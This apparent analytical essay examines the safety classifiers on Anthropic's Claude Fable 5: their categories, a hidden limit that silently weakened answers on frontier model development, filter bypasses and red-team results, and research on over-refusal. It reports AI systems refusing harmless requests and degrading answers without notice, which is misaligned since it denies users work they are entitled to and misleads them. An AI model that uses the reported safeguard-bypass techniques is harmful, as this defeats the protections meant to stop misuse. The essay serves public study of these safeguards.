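Anthropic had long run a filter that blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. The company widened its filters because of a new, more capable group of models called Mythos. In April 2026 it gave the first Mythos model only to selected organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released two versions of the next model, which differ only in their filters. Claude Mythos 5 went to the same kind of vetted partner, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone.

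Anthropic's launch announcement gave two reasons why the narrow bioweapons filter might no longer be enough. Well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous biological research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, several models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

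Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" set off the filter the day after the launch.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a cybersecurity filter that works in two steps. A probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the filter uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. The filter covers exploiting software flaws as well as other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to another. It also covers "dual-use" work, which could help either an attacker or a defender, so a security engineer testing her own company's network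 would have to use Opus instead.

A third category covers distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude for competing models in "authoritarian countries". It said it was worried that somebody could release the copied abilities without safeguards.

The fourth category is frontier model development, or work on building the most capable language models. The launch announcement explained the other three categories but left out this one, which appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

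### The hidden limit and its reversal

Anthropic at first silently weakened answers about frontier model development instead of using a fallback. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which names three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of its parameters.

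An engineer might ask Fable how to split the training of a large model across thousands of chips. If a visible fallback sent her question to Opus, she would know that Opus had answered and could look for help elsewhere. Under the hidden limit, she might spend days testing poor advice or blame her own plan.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also wrote, "Using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service," and added that enforcing this rule through safeguards would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

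Researchers and developers objected within hours. Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and give developers who connected their own software to Fable a reason for each refusal. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company admitted "that was the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Anthropic explained that it had hidden the limit because people can probe a visible filter, and a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to release.

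Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The new version describes the visible fallback and omits the 0.03% estimate. That figure was for the hidden limit, and the company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible filter may therefore catch more traffic than originally estimated.

The reversal changed what happened to a flagged request but kept the category. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category.

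### The export order and a broader cyber filter

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a reported bypass of Fable's filters. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

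The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an additional cyber classifier that Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor. It says the new classifier blocks the bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which affects programmers with no interest in hacking.

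Anthropic did not say whether the government had made the new classifier a condition for lifting the order. Either way, the company had a strong reason to accept more false positives, because the order had taken Fable away from all of its customers.

### The state of each category by autumn

Anthropic first substantially narrowed the filters on 7 August, when it released the retrained biology filter. The new version was meant to let through many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and to let Fable help doctors and nurses more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A pharmacy student's question about how snake venom lowers blood pressure would probably get through, but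 a chemist trying to turn a venom into a drug would probably still get an answer from Opus.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with a narrower cyber filter. Users can now ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the version that a computer runs. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect and attackers often do not, so a search in a compiled program is more likely to be part of an attack. Requests for exploits and for penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system, also still go to Opus.

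Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filter. Customers had pressed for fewer interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives no error rates, but reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

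In the same release, Anthropic tightened its measures against distillation. New accounts that connect their own software to Fable 5.1 cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's previous thinking. This blocks a publicly documented copying technique.

The announcement of Fable 5.1 does not mention the limit on frontier model development, and the system card's contents list has no section on it. The limit is still in place, however. Fable 5.2 came out in November, and an Anthropic help page covering all three Fable versions still lists classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier model development.

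| Category | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests go to Opus | Everyday health and school questions allowed; life-science research goes to Opus |
| Cybersecurity | Offensive and dual-use work goes to Opus | Searches for flaws in source code allowed; other offensive and dual-use work goes to Opus |
| Distillation | Suspected copying attempts go to Opus | Filter kept, with stronger measures against copying |
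| Frontier model development | Fable gives a weakened answer without notice | Requests go to Opus with a notice, as they have since June |

The table leaves out the temporary widening of the cyber filter in July, as well as other models. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have classifiers for distillation and frontier model development, so these two categories have spread beyond Fable 5, which introduced them. The broad biology fallback is still limited to Fable 5. Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects in biology, does not have it.

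Developers also pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology, distillation or frontier-development classifiers stop before Fable has written anything, including harmless requests blocked by mistake. It doesn't charge for those that the cyber classifier stops at that stage. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for.

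### The three questions for each category

The biology filter expanded enormously in June, but its purpose was still to keep people from using the model to make weapons. Anthropic stated that purpose at the launch, admitted that the filter was too broad, and narrowed it two months later. The June change was scope expansion, not function creep as Koops defines it. It still seriously inconvenienced biologists, many of whom remain unable to use Fable for their work.

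The answers for cybersecurity are similar, although the July classifier is a harder case. Anthropic developed it in private with government officials, and users learned of it when the company announced Fable's return. But in that announcement, Anthropic explained the reason for the change and disclosed the resulting false positives. Getting the model back on sale was surely part of the motive, and a critic could argue that it was the real purpose, but the classifier still targets help with cyberattacks, so the filter did the same kind of job after the change.

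Anthropic openly announced its decision to filter distillation at launch and stated the purpose. It is less clear that this is the same kind of purpose as that of the other filters. Copying Claude's abilities leads to harm only if the copy lacks safeguards and someone else misuses it, but the copy can compete with Claude as soon as it is released. The filter therefore protects Anthropic's business more directly than it prevents harm, though the launch announcement gave only the safety reason. Fewer people seem to have objected to this category, perhaps because large distillation operations often use thousands of fake accounts, a practice that is hard to defend.

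The limit on frontier model development was the least transparent of the four. Researchers objected after the system card disclosed it, and their objections succeeded within two days, but a user could not tell that the rule had weakened her answer. The visible fallback largely fixed this, and a blocked developer can see from Anthropic's separate reason code which rule to dispute.

Fable 5 had all four categories at launch, but function creep can also happen from one model to the next. Anthropic described Fable's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, and someone who had accepted a filter against biological weapons had little reason to expect one against designing AI chips. "Function creep" is therefore a fair criticism of the hidden limit, but a weaker one of the visible version, because people can now see the rule and argue about its purpose.

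### Safety or market position

Anthropic based the limit on a concern in its February 2026 risk report that it could speed up other developers whose systems would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". If Fable helps a careless company build an equally powerful model, Anthropic's precautions do nothing to stop people misusing that model. Anthropic added that it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

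The system card makes another safety argument that does not depend on competitors being careless. If Claude had harmful goals that nobody had noticed, it could sabotage research at any laboratory that relied on it, and Anthropic could not monitor that work as closely as its own. Anthropic thought such sabotage unlikely. It judged that the limit, together with its terms of service, moderately reduced this risk because the limit gives other frontier developers less reason to use Fable.

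Anthropic's tests only modestly support the first argument. The company judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and it found no sign that AI had lastingly doubled the pace of the company's progress. In biology, it said it was much less clear than for earlier models whether Mythos 5 had crossed the next danger threshold. A model can speed up research without replacing researchers, so the tests do not refute the argument, but the published evidence of danger was weaker for AI development than for biology.

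Nathan Lambert, who builds downloadable open models, thought the limit had more to do with competition. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible cyber and biology filters as consistent, even if they annoyed people, but asked why Anthropic had not built the same kind for AI research. He argued that if the company truly considered frontier training dangerous, it would not have released Fable with such an unclear safeguard in that area. He described the hidden limit as one of several "market entrenchment tactics".

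Anthropic adopted a visible filter the next day, which answers the part of Lambert's argument that depended on inconsistency but not his broader worry. He thinks researchers outside the largest companies help keep AI safe by studying it independently, and a visible filter can still deny them the best tool for that work.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, was concerned about the reputation of AI safety and wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He did not say in that sentence that Anthropic's reason was false. But even if Anthropic was sincere, people who suspect a commercial motive behind one safety rule may doubt the others.

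Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic continued to use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. In his view, this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. He proposed instead that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier work, and that everyone else should have access (Fortune, 2026). He claimed that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but a competitor with full access could use Fable to build something better.

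Howard's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger than his proposal. Anthropic said it was concerned about the overall pace of AI development, and its own research adds to that pace. To justify the unequal treatment, it has to argue that its safeguards are better than other companies'. That may be true, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it.

The blogger thezvi partly defended the policy in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, though he called the hidden version a serious mistake and praised the quick reversal. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable to build frontier models, even if some of those reasons were competitive. He also argued that without filters, the public would realistically have had only Opus, not an unfiltered Fable.

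Under this defence, the limit may be partly commercial without being wrong. Many companies forbid customers to use their products to build rivals. But if that is the justification, Anthropic should state it among the filter's purposes so that customers can judge the limit as a business rule.

### Why one category can serve both purposes

Most of the companies that could use Fable to build a dangerous frontier model compete with Anthropic. When one of them asks for help with a training system, a refusal may slow the spread of a risky technology and also protect Anthropic's sales. Either purpose can produce the same block, and Anthropic's staff may sincerely hold both.

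Telling whether the filters serve safety or enforce the ban on competing models requires cases where the two purposes would lead to different decisions. For example, a small company that trains a customer service model may take business from Anthropic, but it adds almost nothing to the risk of a catastrophe, so its requests would be blocked only by a filter meant to enforce the ban. Anthropic says that its classifiers target frontier development narrowly and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. If they behave that way, that favours the safety explanation. Outsiders can now partly test this because the fallback is visible.

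The spread of the category to Opus 5 is less informative, because a safety rule based on ability and a commercial rule would both cover it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 rates Opus 5 as close to the Mythos models in AI research, and a more capable model is also more useful to a competitor.

Internal records could show which purpose determined the boundary. Useful ones would include the original proposal, the examples that employees marked as allowed or forbidden, and any discussion of particular competitors. The public system card uses the term "competitive use safeguards" for the hidden limit in its section on model welfare. This is a small clue that at least some employees thought of the limit in terms of competition, although the term may simply be shorthand for the rule in the terms of service.

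The exceptions Anthropic allows would be the best evidence of whether its restrictions on AI development have a commercial purpose. Anthropic lets vetted security professionals and life scientists apply for models with looser filters, on the theory that careful users can be trusted with dangerous abilities. Its stated worry about other AI developers is that they may lack adequate safeguards, so the same theory would allow access for a developer whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's. A commercial rule would exclude that developer too, because it would still be a competitor. The announcement of Fable 5.1 describes access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for AI development. This is some evidence of a commercial purpose, but not proof, because Anthropic's argument about undetected sabotage also applies to careful laboratories.

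## How added purposes increase wrongly blocked requests

A harmless request to Claude Fable 5 has to pass classifiers for several unrelated subjects, and each one sometimes makes mistakes. Adding a category therefore tends to increase the number of harmless requests the filter blocks, even if every classifier is accurate on its own.

### How the errors add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a share f of all harmless requests. This share is its false-positive rate. A harmless request gets past the classifier with probability 1 − f. If a filter has k classifiers with the same rate, and their mistakes are independent, the request gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is therefore

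1 − (1 − f)^k

If a filter runs k classifiers that each wrongly block a fraction f of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the filter wrongly blocks a fraction 1 − (1 − f)^k of harmless requests. When f is small, this is slightly less than k times f, so six classifiers block almost six times as many harmless requests as one.

In an invented example, a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its only classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, so it blocks 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. Only 16% of its blocks are correct, because harmless requests are so much more common that even 0.5% of them outnumber all the harmful ones.

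The company then adds five classifiers for other purposes, such as blocking song lyrics and competitors' names, each with the same false-positive rate. Together, the six classifiers wrongly block about 29,600 harmless requests. If the new ones catch no additional harmful requests, only about 3% of blocks now prevent harm. Including the lyrics and competitor questions that the new classifiers correctly block would lower that share further.

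Real classifiers don't make independent mistakes. A novelist's question about a poisoning might set off both a weapons classifier and a violence classifier, but she loses only one answer. The total would stay at 4,995 if all six classifiers flagged the same harmless requests, and would reach 29,970 if no two of them ever flagged the same one. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case. If half of each added classifier's mistakes fall on requests that the first classifier already blocks, and the other half on requests that no other classifier blocks, the total is about 17,500.

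There is little evidence on how much different classifiers' mistakes overlap in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that two classifiers ranked texts more similarly than a classifier and a probe did (a probe reads the model's internal calculations). But all three were built to detect the same weapons content, and the texts were attempted attacks, not harmless requests. A lyrics classifier and a weapons classifier probably share fewer mistakes than two weapons classifiers do, because their subjects differ.

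The chance of a wrong block also grows over a long session. A programming agent might send 50 requests during one task. With one classifier from the example, the chance of at least one wrong block is 22%, and with six independent ones it is 78%. In practice, a session about vaccines may trigger a filter repeatedly while one about gardening never does, so wrong blocks affect fewer sessions than this calculation suggests but disrupt those sessions more.

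The same problem arises within a single answer. Every word an output classifier scores is another chance for a mistake, and one flag stops the rest of the answer. Sharma and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word would not be enough to trigger a flag.

None of these figures includes the blocks that a new rule makes correctly. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests are about a competitor, and a brand classifier catches 95% of them. Those 19,000 blocks don't count as false positives, because the rule is meant to catch such questions. But answering them would have hurt nobody, so the blocks prevent no harm, and there are nearly four times as many of them as the first classifier's mistakes. A company can therefore report a low false-positive rate for every category and still refuse many harmless requests.

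### More categories, broader categories and wider margins

A filter may block more harmless requests than before because the company added a category, broadened an old one, or became more cautious about doubtful cases, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the filter has gained a purpose.

The chemical weapons filter that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 has instructions to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. The rule is sensible because attackers use codes to hide their requests. But it also covers a child teaching the model a secret alphabet, or a fantasy writer teaching it an invented language. A more accurate classifier would still block these conversations because they fall under the rule.

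A wider safety margin leaves the category alone and changes what happens to doubtful requests. Suppose the classifier gives a request a probability p of being harmful. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering then has an average cost of p × H, and blocking has an average cost of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

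If answering a harmful request is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than one chance in 10,000 of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be harmless, but the policy can still be right. If missing a breach of a brand rule is only about as bad as blocking a harmless request, the threshold for that rule is one half, and the company should not block requests that are probably fine. These thresholds depend on accurate probabilities and on how bad a harmful answer would be, which nobody can measure for a catastrophe.

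Anthropic gives another reason for a wide margin. A jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past the safeguards, often works only for requests near the boundary. If the boundary is set so that requests near it are harmless, the jailbreak gives the attacker nothing dangerous. The company made the margin on Fable 5's cybersecurity filter much larger than in any earlier launch.

A reported drop in false positives can reflect both a narrower filter and a more accurate one. Anthropic attributed the 60% drop in false positives from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter partly to its decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which the filter had previously been meant to catch. That decision narrowed the filter without making it more accurate, so the 60% figure overstates how much the classifier itself improved.

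### What Anthropic measured on its weapons filters

The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and the improved version refused 1.74%. Both covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues then applied the improved method to chemical weapons alone. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, this filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a rough figure because it represents only 19 conversations.

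One would expect a narrower category to have the lower rate, but the two filters also differed in other ways. The broader filter's training data included attacks generated by a language model. The researchers left such attacks out of the chemical weapons filter's training data because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful ones and confused the classifier.

The cost of the chemical weapons filter also varied enormously with the kind of text:

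| Text | Share wrongly blocked, or increase in refusals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions | 1.5% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions | 26% |

The average user would hardly notice this filter, but it could block a quarter of the answers for someone asking advanced chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifier was not capable enough in chemistry to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer specialist questions while catching the same share of attacks, which supports that explanation.

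Like Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, the 2026 successor has two stages. A probe screens requests and sends anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more compute. Sharma and colleagues tested it for a month from 1 December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", in which a filter scores real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, but the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the requests the probe flagged would have gone through.

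That 0.05% may overstate the false-positive rate, since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. The researchers compare it with the previous year's 0.38%, but in their newer tests a filter of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Much of the drop must therefore have come from something other than the new design, perhaps different thresholds.

The newer filter also seemed harder to break. Attackers recruited by Anthropic found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older rate they would have found about four, so finding only one is encouraging but not strong evidence that the new design is more secure. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a difference that doesn't show up in an average over all traffic.

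### What users of Fable 5 lost

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 0.05% figure above is per request, so the two rates can't be compared directly. If a session has ten requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of requests, which would still be ten times the successor filter's rate. Anthropic's figure includes justified fallbacks and averages over many people who never mention biology or hacking.

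*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an individual, used questions close to the boundary instead. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and ran each question in a separate Claude Code session. The tester included mathematics, philosophy and econometrics to check whether the filter left unrelated subjects alone. School biology, college chemistry and college medicine were ordinary coursework near the filter's subject, while virology and computer security were subjects the filter might be expected to target.

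Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The filter blocked all 15 questions in biology, 11 in virology, nine in chemistry and eight in medicine, and none in the other four subjects. One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes.

The 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, and would have been much lower with more mathematics and less biology in the test. Fifteen questions are too few to show that the filter treated school biology more strictly than virology, though the contrast between biology and mathematics is too large to be chance. The tester warns that Anthropic can retune the filter at any time, so the result describes only the filter as it was when tested.

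Anthropic meant to block almost all biology questions at launch, so a filter that stopped 15 out of 15 was probably working roughly as intended, not "mis-firing" as the page describes it. The wrong blocks probably came from a very broad category and a wide margin. The result is also consistent with Anthropic's 5% figure, because a filter can leave most sessions untouched and still block nearly everything a biology student asks.

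The August rewrite cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which gives a rough idea of how the old filter had performed. If the tests used the same requests before and after, and the new filter lets through only what it should, then at least that share of the old biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standard.

An average reduction of 85% can leave some users no better off. For example, the old filter might have caused 100 fallbacks, 90 for everyday health and school questions and ten for professional research. If the new filter still stops all ten research requests but only five of the others, the total drops by 85% and the researchers gain nothing. This is close to what Anthropic describes, since virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic still says in *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November,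 that less capable models handle many flagged queries in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic checked that the retrained filter would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests. Its announcement doesn't include the rate at which the filter misses them, so outsiders know that wrongly blocked requests fell sharply, but not whether the miss rate changed.

### Refusals by the models themselves

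Models also refuse harmless requests on their own, and researchers have studied these refusals for longer than those caused by filters. Two sets of test questions have shaped this work. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that people wrote to sound dangerous. OR-Bench, which came later, has 80,000 automatically generated ones in ten categories. Both consist of difficult cases, so a model that refuses 20% of them may refuse hardly anything in ordinary use.

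Models sometimes refuse harmless questions. A typical example is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. In the two larger models, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose above 90% as training continued, and the rate for harmless requests that resembled them rose with it to over 20%.

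One explanation for wrongly blocked requests is that training a model on one request also changes its response to others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. One study measured this similarity during training and found that it stayed high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful requests also taught it to refuse the look-alikes. An external classifier is usually a language model too, so it may well make mistakes for the same reason.

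In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found that models refused more often when users introduced themselves as legal professionals. They gave four small open models 1,000 harmless OR-Bench requests about subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an introduction such as "I am a defense lawyer". Courts and law firms run small models like these on their own computers to keep case files confidential.

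Three of the models refused significantly more often when the user claimed a legal role, and the effect was generally stronger for a national supreme court than for a defence lawyer. Two of them refused more often for a user who claimed to be a lawyer than for one who told them to ignore their restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused almost nothing either way.

The researchers also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. With the supreme court introduction, Llama 3.1 refused 69% of the paragraphs in English, up from 19%. In German, its refusal rate rose only from 26% to 29%. Two of the other models refused almost no paragraphs. Over-refusal rates therefore depend on the model, language and wording, and a court that tested its system only in German would have missed most of the problem.

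Kucherenko and colleagues point to a similar result in cybersecurity, where Campbell and others found in 2026 that models refused defenders' requests more often when the defenders said they had permission. The two studies suggest that a professional who is open about a sensitive task can be worse off than one who gives no context. They don't show that this happens with the latest large models, or that an external filter would make the same mistake.

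### Who bears the errors

Wrong blocks are concentrated among people whose ordinary work resembles something dangerous, such as chemists, nurses, security engineers and criminal lawyers. These people may also benefit most from a good answer. A company that looks only at the average over all traffic will underestimate their losses, because people planning holidays and writing emails far outnumber them.

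The effect of a block also depends on how the customer reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's filter flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the user automatically got an answer from Opus 4.8. Developers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback. A small business's customers might therefore see an error message for a request that would get a slightly weaker answer in Anthropic's own apps.

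An agent can lose more than one answer when a filter wrongly blocks a request. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The person who ran the MMLU test noted that where several agents work together, one such error can spread and halt the session that started them all. Hours of work are then lost, although the filter's statistics record a single block.

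Adding commercial purposes to a filter would change which users have legitimate requests blocked. A weapons filter mostly affects specialists, but a filter on song lyrics would affect music teachers, and one on competitors' names would affect anyone comparing products. A user whose work touches several filtered categories, such as a journalist writing about a drug company's lawsuit against a rival, would face the combined error rate of all of them.

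### How much harm the blocks prevent

Judging a filter requires weighing its wrong blocks against the harm it prevents. The published evidence of prevented harm comes from tests, not from counts of attacks that failed. Anthropic concluded in the system card for Fable 5 that the unprotected model could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2025 that their filter raised the share of attempted attacks that failed from 14% to 95%. Both results are good reasons to have a filter, but neither shows how many people try such attacks or how many of them would succeed without the model.

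The ratio of wrongly blocked to correctly blocked requests depends heavily on how many requests are harmful. If the invented chatbot received ten harmful requests in a million instead of 1,000, its single classifier would wrongly block more than 500 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. That might be acceptable if it prevented an epidemic. But without knowing the true number of harmful requests, nobody can tell whether a given filter blocks 20 or 20,000 innocent people for each dangerous one.

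A block may also prevent less than it seems to, because attackers can use other tools. July's extra cyber classifier is an example. It targets a bypass that researchers at Amazon had used to get Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. By Anthropic's own account, the classifier added little direct protection while wrongly blocking more routine programming requests. It may still have been worthwhile if the same bypass could have led to something worse.

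Wrongly blocked requests can also cause harm. A security engineer who can't get help may take longer to fix a flaw, and a nurse may have to rely on a weaker answer. These losses are even harder to count than attacks, because nobody reports that a flaw could have been fixed a day earlier.

Missing evidence matters less for a brand or contract rule, because the company can estimate what a breach would cost, and the loss would not be catastrophic. If the company can't show that the rule's benefit exceeds the value of the answers it blocks, it can't justify the rule by the risk of an unknown disaster.

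### Better classifiers and wider scope

The best reply to the arithmetic is that the false-positive rate, f, can change. If a company adds five classifiers and also improves all six, it can cover more subjects and make fewer mistakes. To keep the total at 0.5%, the rate of the example's single classifier, each of the six would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, roughly a sixth of the original.

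Filters can improve enough to refuse less even as their scope grows. The 2025 filter that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals covered only chemical weapons. The 2026 filter also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it refused 0.05% of traffic, about an eighth as much. Six independent classifiers as good as the 2026 filter would together refuse about 0.3% of traffic, less than the 2025 filter did alone.

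Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that writing down what a filter should permit and training it on examples of that content greatly improved its ability to catch attacks at a fixed rate of false positives. In early experiments, they also reduced false positives by adding subjects that one version blocked too often to the next version's permitted list.

To address the similarity problem, Lu and colleagues trained the model to represent harmful requests and harmless look-alikes differently internally before giving it the usual safety training. This reduced over-refusal while keeping most of the safety benefit. They tested the method on five collections, but the training examples came from one of them, XSTest, so the results on the other four are more convincing.

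Another approach is to have a classifier write an argument that a request is innocent, then an argument that it is harmful, and compare the two. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes such a classifier, which did better than earlier guardrails of similar size. Writing out the arguments takes time, so the same team built a version that works without generating the text. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), this version ran about 19 times faster with similar accuracy.

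These results make it plausible that filters will keep improving, but they all concern harmful content. A weapons filter can improve because experts largely agree on what is dangerous and a company will pay for weeks of work on the boundary. It is less clear that anyone would put as much work into a rule on brand names, or that a classifier could ever tell a lawful parody from an infringing copy. Accuracy doesn't transfer automatically even between collections of harmful requests. One version of the dual-hypothesis classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on the collection it was trained for but 0.68 on another. A version trained for that second collection scored 0.82 on it.

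Six improved classifiers may make fewer mistakes than one old one, but a single improved classifier would make fewer still. Using the 2026 figures, one classifier refuses 500 requests in a million, while six refuse about 3,000. A company that has improved its classifiers can use the gain either to answer more harmless requests or to add new categories without users noticing a rise in refusals.

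## How widened purposes affect trust

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to compare two phone contracts and the filter blocks her question. She may be annoyed at getting no answer. If she learns that the rule protects one of the chatbot company's business partners, she may also object to the reason. And if the chatbot answered the same question last month, when the company described the filter as protection against weapons and cyberattacks, she may start to doubt what else the company says about it.

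Adding a purpose to a filter can provoke all three reactions, but only the reaction to discovering an unannounced change is specific to function creep. That reaction is also the hardest to study. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how people react to refusals, but the evidence on changed purposes comes from real events in which several other things were happening at once.

### Experiments on refusals

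Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot responses from 480 people in the United States. Each participant got a question and a motive to imagine. For example, they might ask how to light a fire without matches because they were going camping, or because they needed to destroy evidence. The chatbot then gave a full answer or one of four more restrictive responses. On a seven-point scale, full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, 5.4 for transparency and 5.5 for willingness to use the chatbot again. The table shows how many points lower the four restrictive responses scored.

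| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Refusal that offers related information | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Deliberately vague answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

Participants found refusals more acceptable when they came with a reason, but still much preferred an answer. The imagined motive hardly affected satisfaction. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether the response matched what participants expected, although they rated this just after reading the response, so the rating may partly reflect how satisfied they already were.

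Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer, which gives general information without mentioning that anything is missing. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than an honest refusal with a reason. But the answer gave no sign that it was incomplete, so these ratings apply only to users who haven't found out. Researchers' anger at the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, which also weakened answers without notice, suggests that users' opinions can change quickly once they find out.

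People can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the whole system. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each rated 18 chatbot responses. The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, with or without a short reason. When it refused two, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

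Overall ratings of the system, which covered trust, competence and usefulness, did not differ significantly between groups, even for the chatbot that never refused. But participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated that chatbot 0.41 points higher than the ones that did refuse. Participants in general were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate.

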